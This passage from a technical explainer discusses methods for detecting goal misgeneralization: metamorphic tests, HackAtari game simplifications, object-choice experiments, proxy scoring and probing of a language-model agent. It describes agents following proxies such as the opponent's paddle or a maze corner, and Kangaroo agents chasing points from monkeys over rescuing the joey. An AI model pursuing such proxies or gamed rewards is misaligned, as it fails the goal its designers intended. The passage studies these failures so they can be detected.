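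The researcher then runs the policy on both members of each pair. Comparing action probabilities at a single step takes little compute and involves no sampling noise, because the network gives the same probabilities whenever it receives the same image. But small differences can add up over an episode. If the total variation distance is 0.05 at each of 20 steps, the two routes could diverge in as many as 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, of episodes. A large difference at one step may also have no effect on the return, so it is sensible to measure both action probabilities and whole episodes. For whole episodes, the researcher also needs to know how much two runs of the same maze differ by chance.

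Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots*, show how much the threshold matters. They tested five models that control simulated robot arms from camera images and written instructions. Replacing a verb with a synonym, adding an irrelevant object or altering the lighting should not have affected the arm's path, while negating the instruction or moving the target should have. They applied all five changes to each of 1,864 successful runs, which gave 9,320 pairs of original and changed runs. They compared paths using the Fréchet distance, which is the largest gap between two paths when their points are matched to make that gap as small as possible.

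With thresholds of 10, 20 and 30 centimetres, 77%, 48% and 25% of the pairs violated their relation. These overall rates are less informative than comparisons between relations at the same threshold, because the researchers set the thresholds at about the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances in a preliminary analysis. Counting the distances above those percentiles would give about 80%, 50% and 20%. At the 30-centimetre threshold, adding an irrelevant object caused the highest violation rate in 14 of 20 combinations of model and task. However, the researchers placed the object only 10 centimetres from the target, where it could have been in the gripper's way, so some of the changes in path may have been justified.

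Their tests found problems that an ordinary success check missed. Even at the loosest threshold, they flagged 882 pairs that had passed that check. In a sample, experts identified failures that included collisions, unstable movements and needlessly long paths.

The statistical test should use the pairing between results from the same maze. Suppose a mouse reaches the cheese in 160 of 200 mazes with grey walls and in 152 of the same mazes with blue walls. If we treat these as two separate samples, 80% and 76% differ by less than one standard error. But suppose the mouse solved eight mazes only with grey walls and none only with blue. McNemar's test, described in the section on training probes, gives 8² / 8 = 8, which is above the threshold of 3.84. With so few disagreements, an exact calculation is better. If colour made no difference, the probability that all eight would favour the same colour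 is 2 × (½)⁸, or 0.8%.

### Two tools and what they have found

Gimitest is an open-source tool that can run such tests on policies in many standard simulators. These simulators have one function that starts an episode and another that carries out an action. Gimitest wraps both, so testers can run their own code before and after each call to change the state, check the policy's behaviour or record results. Testers still have to supply the relation.

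Gross and colleagues tested the easier-version relation on a CartPole policy. They took starting positions from which the policy balanced the pole, made the pole more upright, and found over 100 cases in which the policy then failed. We cannot calculate a failure rate without knowing how many starts they tried. The relation is most reliable when the pole starts nearly at rest, because a pole that is already swinging back towards the vertical can be harder to catch from a smaller angle. They report that the failures typically involved higher or negative starting angles and positions. If negative angles are overrepresented, the policy also violates CartPole's left-right symmetry.

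*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) uses metamorphic relations differently. Its method, LEGIBLE, extracts simple rules from a trained agent's observed behavior, such as "don't go north if there is a wall to the north". It then applies a relation, such as a quarter turn, to produce the matching rules for the other directions. It forces the policy to follow these new rules and checks whether the average score rises. If the score rises, the policy had probably learned something in one situation that it failed to apply in others. This test avoids the problem of ties, because replacing one best action with another does not raise the score.

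In six levels of PAC-Man, between 8% and 16% of the rule sets revealed a weakness, compared with at most 4% of random rule sets. In five driving environments, 5% to 16% did, but random rule sets did better in three of them. Tappler and colleagues suggest that their relations may have suited those environments poorly, or that the policies had other kinds of faults.

They tested each rule set for significance at the 5% level, so up to about 5% of useless rule sets could pass by chance, and the lowest driving result is no higher than 5%. They also treated the runs with and without rules as separate samples. Starting both from the same states and comparing the results in pairs would probably have detected smaller effects.

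Following the rules can improve a policy. With a combination of useful rule sets, the average score on the largest PAC-Man level rose from 1,591 to 2,014, while training the policy for twice as long gave a score of 1,552. But walking into walls is a gap in skill, not evidence that the agent has the wrong goal. Any other violation calls for the same caution, because a test that measures only the score cannot distinguish a lost skill from goal misgeneralization.

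### What a violation or a pass can show

Suppose someone claims that a policy's behaviour depends only on goal-relevant features, which in the maze are the positions of the mouse, the cheese and the walls. The policy must then give the same action probabilities for any two images in which those features are the same. A single valid pair with different probabilities refutes the claim, provided the difference is too large to be a rounding error. Strictly speaking, any real difference refutes it, however small, so the researcher should decide beforehand how large a difference matters.

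*Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (Peng and Nair, 2026) gives a strict example from outside reinforcement learning, testing neural networks that predict the cheapest workable settings for an electricity grid. Peng and Nair wrote 13 relations that the predictions should satisfy. For example, renumbering the grid's junctions should change nothing once the answers are matched to the right equipment. They excluded one relation on one grid because the conventional solver's costs for the two versions differed by about seven parts in a billion, above their limit of one part in a billion. All 17 configurations they tested (two trained models and 15 untrained comparisons) violated at least six relations, and at least four even with a tolerance a thousand times looser. In one of the trained models, they traced some of the discrepancies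 to how features were computed before the network ran, including an indexing bug.

Passing is much weaker evidence. As *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) notes, a system without violations may still contain faults. Passing supports the claim only for the transformations and states that the researcher sampled, but for those we can put a number on the support. Suppose that the true share of mazes in which recolouring causes a violation is p. The probability of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 for n = 300 gives

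p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

so a researcher who finds no violations in 300 trials can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. A useful approximation for the upper limit is 3/n, so getting it down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials.

The trials must be independent. If the 300 images come from only ten mazes, and images from the same maze nearly always give the same result, there are effectively only about ten trials. The upper limit is then 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%. The limit also applies only to the distribution the researcher sampled, so 300 passes with grey and blue walls do not establish a limit on the failure rate with red ones. Even a broad sample can miss a rare trigger. If one colour in 10,000 makes the mouse turn round, 300 random colours have only a 3% chance of including it. Searching deliberately for violations may find such a case sooner, but if it finds none, the 3/n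 rule does not apply, because the trials were not a random sample.

### Why each invariance test needs a partner

A policy can pass invariance tests even if its actions don't depend on the cheese. A policy that always moves left passes every test that requires its action probabilities to stay the same, however many trials are run. It would fail a mirror test, which requires the probabilities of left and right to swap when the input is mirrored, but a policy that chooses all five actions with equal probability would pass that test too.

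Each invariance test therefore needs a paired test that changes something the policy should respond to. In the maze, the paired test moves the cheese and keeps the rest of the image the same. The researcher should choose new positions that change the best first move, since otherwise the mouse's original move is still correct. The researcher should then report how often the policy switches to the new best move, alongside how often recolouring changes its behaviour.

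The table shows how four hypothetical policies would perform in typical mazes if they break ties evenly. The diagonal in the fourth column runs from the bottom left to the top right, so reflecting the maze across it swaps up with right and down with left.

| Policy | Recolour the walls | Mirror left and right | Reflect across the diagonal | Move the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the cheese | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
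| Always moves left | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Chooses all actions equally often | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Goes to the top-right corner | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |

The corner-seeking policy passes the diagonal test because that reflection leaves the top-right corner where it is. A symmetry test can expose a proxy only if the transformation changes what the proxy calls for. The left-right mirror does this, but it also moves the mouse's starting point to the bottom right, where it never was in training, so a failure could be due to the unfamiliar start. Moving the cheese avoids this problem and exposes all three bad policies.

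The same reasoning limits what we can learn from testing networks with built-in symmetry. Van der Pol and colleagues constrained a network's weights so that it would be equivariant whatever it learned, and it learned faster than ordinary networks on CartPole, a grid world and Pong. A network built to respect left-right mirror symmetry cannot learn to prefer the right-hand side in every maze. It will also pass the mirror test before any training, so passing is no evidence that it has learned to look for cheese.

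Some policies pass invariance tests by ignoring their input. Peng and Nair warn that untrained networks can appear consistent because their outputs are nearly constant. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found a similar problem in trained robot models. The models hardly reacted to variations in the wording of their instructions, and further experiments indicated that they tended to ignore the instructions completely. Other modest changes, for example to the camera angle or the robot's starting position, cut their success rate from 95% to below 30%.

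*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with three models that succeeded more than 90% of the time on the standard version of the same benchmark. It argues that they appeared stable under changes to objects and instructions largely because they had overfit. When the researchers changed the positions of objects in one group of tasks, two models never succeeded, and the third succeeded 38% of the time.

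The partner test has to check that the new action is correct, not just that behaviour changes. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) separates changes to a robot's situation that alter the action it needs from changes that do not, and reports the results separately. In two types of robot model, it found policies that responded to the instruction and visually tracked the scene, yet chose the wrong action because they had tied each instruction to a particular action. Training had allowed this because it included too few cases in which the same instruction required different actions in different scenes. A test that checked only whether the output changed when the instruction or the scene did could have passed these policies.

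## What agents do when cues are removed or set against each other

Moving the cheese shows whether a policy responds to it. If the mouse ignores the move, researchers still have to find out which cue it follows instead and whether it can still find its way through a maze. To do this, they use removal tests and choice tests. In a removal test, they take away or simplify one cue and measure how much performance drops. In a choice test, they put two possible goals in the same level and record which one the agent reaches.

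### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Pong is a video version of table tennis, with two paddles and a ball. In the Atari game, the computer moves the opponent's paddle by a fixed rule, up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it. The opponent's paddle is therefore usually at about the same height as the ball, so an agent can work out the ball's height by watching either one.

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier research which found that agents trained on Pong learn to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. When the experimenters hid the opponent, or stopped it from moving after it returned the ball, the agents could no longer catch the ball. As with the end wall in CoinRun, the problem had not shown up in ordinary play.

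Importance maps, a common method of inspection, would not have revealed it either. They mark the parts of an image that most influence a network's output, but they don't show how the network uses those parts. In Pong, the map highlights the ball and both paddles. It would look much the same if the agent read the ball's height from the opponent's paddle and used the ball itself only for timing, so an observer could easily conclude by mistake that the agent watches the ball and aims past the opponent.

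### Changing a game through its memory

The source code of the Atari games is not public, so researchers cannot edit it to change the rules. Delfosse and colleagues' tool, HackAtari, instead overwrites values in the console's memory while the game runs. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, ten memory cells hold the colours of the cars, and setting all ten to zero turns every car black.

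Pong takes more care because two cells hold the height of the opponent's paddle. The game restores one of them at the next step if it is overwritten, so the tool has to change the other. The tool compares the ball's position at successive steps to tell which way it is moving. While the ball is heading towards the agent, the tool holds the opponent's paddle where it hit the ball. The opponent moves normally again once the agent has returned the ball.

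Delfosse and colleagues tested this version on agents trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. A Pong score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so it runs from −21 to 21. The agents averaged 16.0 in the ordinary game and −12.6 when the opponent stood still. Agents trained against the motionless opponent from the start averaged 18.1, so the same kind of network can learn to win the altered game.

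PPO scored zero in two of the nine altered games, Donkey Kong without barrels and Kangaroo without enemies, even when it trained on those versions. For these games, a zero from an agent trained on the original is weak evidence of a shortcut, since the algorithm could not learn the altered game either.

### Why make the games easier?

An agent may do badly on a harder version of a game only because the game is harder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) therefore focused on simplifications, which they define as changes that leave human scores the same or higher. They expanded HackAtari to more than 200 variations and tested agents on 32 of them, across 17 games.

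They compared six algorithms that learn from the screen image. Four (DQN, M-DQN, i-DQN and C51) estimate the return from each action and choose the action with the highest estimate, while PPO and IMPALA adjust the policy directly. The agents trained for 200 million frames on the original games only, then played 30 episodes of each version.

To check that the changes were simplifications, Blüml and colleagues recruited people online to play 15 of the games. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played an altered version for 15. According to the appendix, 160 people completed the study, and 128 remained after the researchers excluded those who had stopped playing properly or had technical trouble, which leaves only eight or nine people per game. The figure of 134 participants also appears in the paper without explanation, so 128 is the better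 one.

Games use different scales, so the study measures the relative change in score after subtracting what random play would earn. If M is the player's score and R is the score of random play, the change is

[(M − R) in the altered game − (M − R) in the original] / |M − R| in the original

In Pong, PPO's score fell from 18 to −15. Random play scores −20.6 in both versions, so PPO's margin over random play fell from 38.6 to 5.6, a drop of 85%. The table shows raw scores for some of the games.

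| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after its shot | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite: ice floes aligned and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies or falling coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
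| Boxing: player coloured red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |

IMPALA performed best of the six, but it still lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games. The loss in Bowling is doubtful. IMPALA's raw score there rose from 45 to 62, and the formula counts this as a loss only because random play scored even higher, with 63 in the original game and 90 in the altered one. The raw scores clearly show the other nine losses.

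In Pong, IMPALA lost only three points, while the other five algorithms all went from winning to losing heavily. The Pong shortcut is therefore common but not inevitable. Blüml and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for IMPALA's resilience, including its network design, how it collects data and how it updates the policy. They did not vary these separately, so their experiment cannot show which matter.

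People improved in 13 of the 15 games. By the formula above, their scores fell by about 5% in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and by about 37% in Ms. Pac-Man, where it altered the maze. Blüml and colleagues call all 15 changes simplifications, but under their definition the human data support that label for only 13. They suggest that tiredness may explain the drop in Ms. Pac-Man.

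The comparison also favours people in some ways. They always played the altered version last, after up to half an hour of practice. They also read a description of the game's objective, which the agents had to infer from the score, and the description for Freeway told them that all the cars had stopped. These advantages weaken the claim that people adapt better than agents, but they matter less for the claim that the altered games are easier, because it is clear without a user study that stopped cars are easier to avoid than moving ones.

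### A shortcut or a picture the network cannot read?

An agent might fail in an altered game because the picture is unfamiliar. If its network can no longer locate the ball, the agent will lose whether or not it had learned a shortcut.

The recoloured games show how plausible this is. Turning the Boxing player red reduced all six algorithms' scores from between 77 and 99 to between −7 and −1, about what random play scores. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break blocks, PPO scored 391 in the original and 413 when all the blocks were red, but only 4 when the paddle and ball were red. These agents probably recognised the important objects by colour, which is a kind of shortcut but doesn't show what they were trying to achieve.

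Blüml and colleagues reply that people handle the same changes without trouble, so a failure must mean the agent had learned to choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. This answers the objection about difficulty better than the one about perception. People have seen objects in different colours all their lives, so their success does not show that a network trained on a single game can still recognise what is in the image.

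Some of the agents tested were object-based. They received either a list of objects and positions instead of an image, or masks that marked where the objects were. Recolouring had little effect on these agents. With one type of mask, PPO scored 96 in Boxing before and after recolouring. But all the object-based agents did much worse after most changes to gameplay. Unfamiliar colours cannot explain those failures, though unfamiliar combinations of positions might.

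The masks also affected which cue the agents relied on in Pong. Two PPO agents that received masks scored 18 and 19 in the original game and still scored 12 against the motionless opponent, while PPO with ordinary images fell to −15. The opponent's paddle was an equally good guide to the ball's height for all of them during training, so the form of the input seems to affect whether an agent uses a shortcut that the training data makes possible.

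An agent can also lose points simply because a change to the game removes what it was rewarded for. In Kangaroo, the player is a mother trying to reach her joey, but punching monkeys also earns points, and agents learn to fight more than to rescue. Removing the monkeys removes their main source of points. The agents had pursued what the score rewarded, so the fault lies at least partly in the reward rather than in how they generalised.

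The choice of simplification can reverse which algorithm does better. When the cars in Freeway stopped, PPO made 8 crossings and IMPALA made 35. In another version with stopped cars, apparently at the edge of the road judging by its name, PPO made 39 and IMPALA made 11. A researcher who tried only one of these versions would have drawn the wrong conclusion about one of the algorithms.

Removing a cue can show that an agent's performance depends on something that changed, but it reveals little about how the agent uses it. In Pong, a more specific test would put the opponent's paddle near the top of the screen while the ball arrives near the bottom. An agent that follows the opponent's paddle should move its own paddle up, one that follows the ball should move it down, and one that cannot interpret the image should do neither reliably.

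### Letting the agent choose between two objects

Brown and Young designed a study around such conflicts. Their agents learned to find one object, such as a red cross, in small mazes. The training objects came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring), giving 12 combinations. Agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step. The maze, the object's position and the agent's starting point changed between episodes.

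They trained 12 agents, one for each object. They then trained eight copies of each agent further, one on each of the eight red or black objects, which produced 96 more agents and a total of 108 for the main analysis. They left blue out of the second stage because it would have given much the same results as red, since each colour uses a single channel of the image.

For the tests, they put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. They added the colour green and two shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, which no agent in the main analysis had trained on. The resulting four colours and six shapes made 24 objects and 276 pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with every pair.

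This design avoids much of the problem of lost skill. An agent that walks straight to a blue cross and ignores a red ring can still navigate, so its choice reflects the objects. An agent that reaches neither object is harder to interpret, because it may be unable to navigate or may not be drawn to either. Mini and colleagues' maze network faced a similar choice between the cheese and the corner, but those are harder to compare because one is an object and the other is a place.

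Training never told these agents how to choose between two objects, so their choices could have been arbitrary. To find out, Brown and Young tried to summarise each agent's preferences with one score per object. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two objects, the predicted probability of choosing A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

This requires an agent's choice rates to be strictly consistent across pairs. If an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the difference within each pair is 1. The difference between A and C must then be 2, so the agent should choose A over C 88% of the time.

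They fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly identified the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, where guessing would get 50%. The preferences were therefore largely consistent, with two qualifications. The figure excludes pairs where the agent's preference showed a gap of less than 10 percentage points. It also comes from a larger set of 298 agents, including 190 trained for a later part of the study, some of them with a second object in the maze that earned no reward.

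The agents generally responded more to shape than to colour. An agent trained on a red cross would tend to prefer a blue cross to a red ring. Earlier research had found the same bias in convolutional networks that classify images. The cross was the strongest feature and black was among the weakest, but the pattern has exceptions, as red and blue both had more influence than the diamond.

Agents also still valued features of the first object they were trained on after three million steps of training on a different one, even when the two objects had no features in common. When the objects shared a feature, agents valued it more strongly and learned less about the second object's new features. Testing an agent only against its latest objective could therefore miss a preference left over from an earlier one.

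### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young explain these effects with a simple model of training. It gives each agent ten numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes, and uses them to calculate a value for every object. If two objects have values v(A) and v(B), the predicted probability of reaching A first is

P(A) = exp(v(A)) / (exp(v(A)) + exp(v(B)) + 1)

where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

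The model then simulates the agent's training history one stage at a time. In each stage, it adjusts the ten numbers to make the agent more likely to reach the current goal, and stops when the goal's value reaches a fixed target. Training on one object also changes the value of other objects that share its features or have features the network tends to confuse with them.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the training history matters. Suppose the target is 1, all features start at 0 and are equally easy to learn, and an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training on a red cross raises "red" and "cross" to 0.5 each. If the next goal is a red ring, its value is already 0.5 because it is red. Training then splits the remaining 0.5 equally between the two features, which raises "red" to 0.75 and "ring" to only 0.25.

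| Training history | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Blue cross, then red ring | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Suppose the agent in the second row is offered a black cross and a black ring. Black has no value for it, so the cross is worth 0.5 and the ring 0.25. The model predicts that the agent will reach the cross first 42% of the time, the ring first 33% of the time, and neither 25% of the time. The agent prefers the shape from its old goal, even though its most recent training rewarded it for finding a ring, because red already accounted for half the reward and the ring shape therefore gained less value.

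In the real model, features differ in how readily the network learns them. Brown and Young estimated these differences, and the tendency to confuse features, from the agents' behaviour. With their estimates, an agent that starts from zero and trains on a red cross would attach about two-thirds of the value to the shape and one-third to the colour. The model's 57 adjustable numbers are the same for every agent, so it predicts an agent's preferences from the training history alone.

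The model's predictions scored 0.151 on a measure of mismatch where 0 is perfect, compared with 0.368 for treating all three outcomes as equally likely. A version that used only the last stage of training did clearly worse, at 0.204. A version that used both stages but left out their order scored 0.153, almost as well as the full model. This is strong evidence that earlier goals matter, but much weaker evidence that the model captures the effect of their order.

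A harder test was to fit the model to agents with one stage of training and then predict the preferences of agents with two. The mismatch was 0.185, compared with 0.264 for the version that considered only the last stage. This suggests that the model captured something general about how these networks learn.

All the agents had the same network design and learning algorithm, and Brown and Young trained only one agent for each history. A different random start might change an agent's preferences, so the overall patterns are more reliable than any single agent's results. The tests also showed preferences only about colour and shape, because no other features varied systematically.

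### Scoring the proxy as well as the intended goal

A choice test needs objects or places that the agent can visibly reach. Many tasks don't offer such a clear choice, but a researcher can often write down a reward for the suspected proxy and score the same episodes on both the intended reward and the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this in their mazes, where the intended reward was 1 for reaching the cheese and the proxy reward was 1 for the first visit to the top-left corner. They trained the agents only on the intended reward and used the proxy reward as a measurement.

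The two scores together separate possibilities that a low score on the intended goal would leave mixed up:

| Intended goal | Proxy | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The agent pursues the intended goal |
| Low | High | The agent has kept its skill but pursues the proxy |
| Low | Low | The agent has lost its skill, or pursues something nobody scored |
| High | High | The level does not separate the two goals |

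When levels with the cheese away from the corner were rare in training, ordinary training produced agents that did badly in such levels at reaching the cheese, the intended goal, but well at reaching the corner, the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues took this as a sign of goal misgeneralization. An agent that had lost the ability to navigate would rarely have reached the corner.

Some of the test mazes had no route to the cheese, so even a perfect agent would score below the maximum. The best guide to the achievable score came from agents trained entirely on levels that separated the goals. The proxy score also needs a baseline, such as how often an agent that moves at random reaches the corner.

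An average over many mazes can hide a mixture of behaviours. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tested 122 cheese positions in one maze, keeping the walls and the mouse's starting point the same, and mapped each agent's score at every position. Some agents found the cheese in only part of the maze, and that part was larger when more of the training levels had separated the goals. Labelling these agents simply "cheese-seeking" or "corner-seeking" would have been wrong.

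Their study also suggests a way to find revealing levels without first naming the proxy. Regret is the best possible return in a level minus the return the agent gets. An agent that heads for the corner will have high regret in levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so a program can find those levels by searching for high regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used such searches to choose training levels. In the corner maze, every version they tried prevented misgeneralization when 1% of the underlying levels separated the goals, whereas ordinary training needed about 10%.

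The search must be able to generate the revealing levels and estimate the best possible return well. In a game with keys and chests, one version of the search with a poor estimate did worse than ordinary training. High regret can come from either a wrong goal or a lost skill, so a tester who found a level this way would still need to check what the agent did there.

With language models, too, it helps to count the different kinds of wrong answer. Barzdukas and colleagues built their model from two artificial policies, "Alice" and "Bob", each of which answered questions under one label and refused them under the other. After training on Alice's label, the model almost always behaved as Alice. Its accuracy fell to zero under Bob's label because it refused the questions, not because it had forgotten the answers.

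### Reading a policy before testing it

The score for a proxy is only useful if somebody suspects the right proxy. With some policies, a researcher can identify a possible proxy by reading the policy. A decision tree, for example, uses simple tests, such as whether the square ahead is free, and each answer leads to another test or to an action.

Decision trees are hard to train by reinforcement learning because their yes-or-no tests do not change smoothly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) presents SYMPOL, a method that overcomes this problem and trains the tree directly. Researchers can therefore read the policy that acts, rather than a tree that approximates a neural network and might behave differently from it in unfamiliar levels.

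In a case study, Marton used SYMPOL to detect goal misgeneralization in DistShift, a small grid world. Marton predicted from the policy's decision tree that the policy would fail when the level changed, and tests on altered levels confirmed it. Marton knew what to change and what to expect before running the tests, so the results could have proved this reading of the tree wrong.

Inspecting a tree can also settle some questions that sampling cannot. If no test in the mouse's tree uses the cheese's position, directly or through another input, then moving the cheese cannot change the mouse's actions in any maze, including untested ones.

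This works only if the tree is small enough to read and its inputs have clear meanings. Tree-based models do poorly on raw images, so an agent that plays from the screen first needs another system to identify the objects, and that system can make mistakes. A readable policy can also still rely on the wrong cue. Blüml and colleagues found that agents based on decision trees lost less than 30% of their score in 9 of the 15 altered games, a better record than that of the image-based agents. But earlier research had found the Pong shortcut in symbolic agents as well as in neural networks.

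## A language-model agent examined with both methods

Probing an agent and testing its behaviour can give four combinations of results. In this table, the feature is the goal's position. An agent passes the behavioural test if it ignores changes that should not matter and responds correctly when the goal moves.

| | Behaviour passes | Behaviour fails |
|---|---|---|
| Probe finds the goal's position | The agent may be using it | The agent may follow a proxy, or may be unable to plan a route |
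| Probe does not find it | The probe has probably missed it | The agent may not recognise the goal, or may have learned to ignore it |

If the agent passes and the probe succeeds, the next step is to change the activations the probe reads and see whether the route changes, since the agent might rely on another copy of the information. If the agent passes but the probe fails, it must still be getting the goal's position from somewhere, so the researcher should try other layers and non-linear probes.

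When the probe succeeds but the behaviour fails, the researcher should check whether the agent still navigates skilfully and, if so, where it goes. The maze network, for example, has channels that track the cheese but often heads for the corner. *Introducing Project Telos* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues) suggests that an agent that looks incompetent might still have a coherent representation of its distance from a different target. Finding that representation would be evidence that the agent was pursuing that target.

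If the probe and the agent both fail on new levels, the researcher should repeat both tests on familiar levels. If both succeed there, the new levels have probably made the goal hard to recognise. If only the agent succeeds there, it may never have needed the goal's position, just as the CoinRun agent seems not to have needed the coin's position.

### The grid task

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to one agent, GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model that generates reasoning text before its answer. They did not train it on the task. The prompt contains a grid with one symbol per square, such as G for the goal and # for a wall, and an instruction to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model replies with up, down, left or right. Each move starts from a fresh prompt,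 so the agent has no record of its earlier moves.

The model sees the whole grid. In other trials that hid squares until the agent came near them, GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls and known dead ends, and GPT-5.1-Thinking, a stronger model, also backtracked needlessly. Such failures would have made it hard to tell whether the agent lacked skill or was not pursuing the goal.

They generated 300 grids, ten for each combination of five sizes and six densities of walls, and ran the agent ten times on each. A shortest-path program computed the best moves. The agent chose one of them 97.3% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15-by-15 grids. In the densest grids, which are mazes of corridors, it did so 66.6% of the time.

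### Four changes that keep the difficulty the same

Arghal and colleagues then reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, transposed it (so that rows became columns), or swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes alters the length of the shortest route. They compared the 300 pairs using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the gains outweigh the losses. No measure differed significantly, with p-values from 0.311 to 0.949 for the success rate and from 0.179 to 0.838 for the share of optimal moves. They conclude that task-relevant information drives the agent's navigation, rather than incidental properties of particular grids.

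To support a claim of equality, a researcher has to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then show that the plausible range of differences lies inside that limit. A non-significant difference is not enough. Suppose reflection lowers accuracy by 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 2. This difference is not significant, and the data are good evidence that accuracy falls by less than 5 points, but not that it falls by less than 3. The reported effect sizes are reassuringly small, at most 0.109, but they do not replace such an interval.

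The comparison could also miss a strong directional bias. If the agent is better at going right than left, mirroring makes a grid harder when the goal was on the right and easier when it was on the left. If the original grids include both kinds equally often, the gains and losses cancel. The equivariance test described earlier would be more sensitive to such a bias, because it compares matching actions instead of average scores. Arghal and colleagues had asked whether directional preferences might explain some of the agent's errors in early runs.

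### A key with no door

Three further environments had a key in the grid. When the agent needed the key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded in every run. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent handles intermediate goals reliably.

The second environment had a key but no door, so the key was useless and adding it should not have changed the agent's route. This was therefore an invariance test, and the agent did not fully pass it. The agent reached the goal in 98.9% of runs but picked up the key in 17%, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Non-optimal moves were rare, so those towards the key made up only about 2% of all moves. The 75% figure also needs a baseline, because some non-optimal moves would head towards the key's square even if the key were not there.

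The third environment had two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It succeeded in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without the key. The researchers say the bias toward the key lowered success, but with about 100 pairs, the gap is only about four runs. Even if the outcome differed in only four pairs and the agent did worse with the key in all four, chance alone would produce a split that uneven one time in eight.

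Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model associates keys with progress in games and does not consistently suppress it when the prompt sets a different goal. The prompt printed in the paper explains that keys open doors and stresses picking up the key first, so the model could have made some of the detours by misapplying these instructions. But Sarti (2026), one of the researchers, said in a talk that the prompt for the environment without a door mentioned the key without explaining its purpose. If so, the association with games is a better explanation of the detours.

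### Decoding a map of the grid

The probes use activations from the last three tokens of the prompt, just before the model starts to reason. (Tokens are the units of text a language model processes, and each square of the grid is one token.) Given these activations and a square's coordinates, a probe predicts whether that square holds the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. Applying the probe to every square produces what Arghal and colleagues call a cognitive map.

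A non-linear probe identified between 69.0% and 74.7% of squares correctly, depending on the grid size. The linear probe's best score was 39.1%, on the largest grids. The researchers conclude that the model encodes the grid non-linearly.

The linear probe's design offers another explanation. It adds the contributions of the activations and the coordinates, so the activations raise or lower the score for "goal" by the same amount at every square, and the probe can hardly single out one square as the goal. A fairer test would use linear regression to predict the goal's row and column from the activations alone. The researchers did something similar with the distance to the goal, which a probe can predict without coordinates. The linear probe's average error was 3.40 steps and the non-linear probe's was 3.16, so the large gap almost disappeared.

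The 70% also needs a baseline. In a 7-by-7 grid enclosed by walls, 24 of the 49 squares form the outer wall, and a probe could label those from their coordinates and the size of the grid alone. In the talk, Sarti acknowledged that the probe might do some of the task itself.

The probe usually labelled the goal's square correctly, but it also labelled many nearby squares as the goal. On 15-by-15 grids, its recall for the goal was 87% and its precision was 7%, so it labelled about 12 squares per grid as the goal. Arghal and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model has a coarse map of the approximate positions of the agent and the goal.

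Some of the blur probably comes from how the researchers trained the probe. Each grid has only one goal, so they repeated the rarer kinds of example until all kinds were equally common. Suppose there are 100 walls for every goal and, given the activations, a square has a 2% chance of being the goal and a 98% chance of being a wall. Repeating the goal examples 100 times raises the odds of a goal from 2:98 to 200:98, so the probe labels the square "goal". The blur also changed when the researchers trained a separate probe for each grid size. Those probes had higher precision but missed the goal more often on the larger grids.

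Taking only the single most likely square avoids most of this problem. It gave the goal's exact position in just 20% of the largest grids, though the average error was under two steps. The agent still made optimal moves on those grids 78.7% of the time. It does not need a precise map at the end of the prompt, because it can refer back to the grid while it reasons.

After the model reasoned, the map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, and recall for the goal fell from 83% to 56%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes the activations encode less about the grid's layout and more about the next action. That is plausible, but they probed only some tokens, and the layout may still be readable from others.

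### Wrong moves that fit the decoded map

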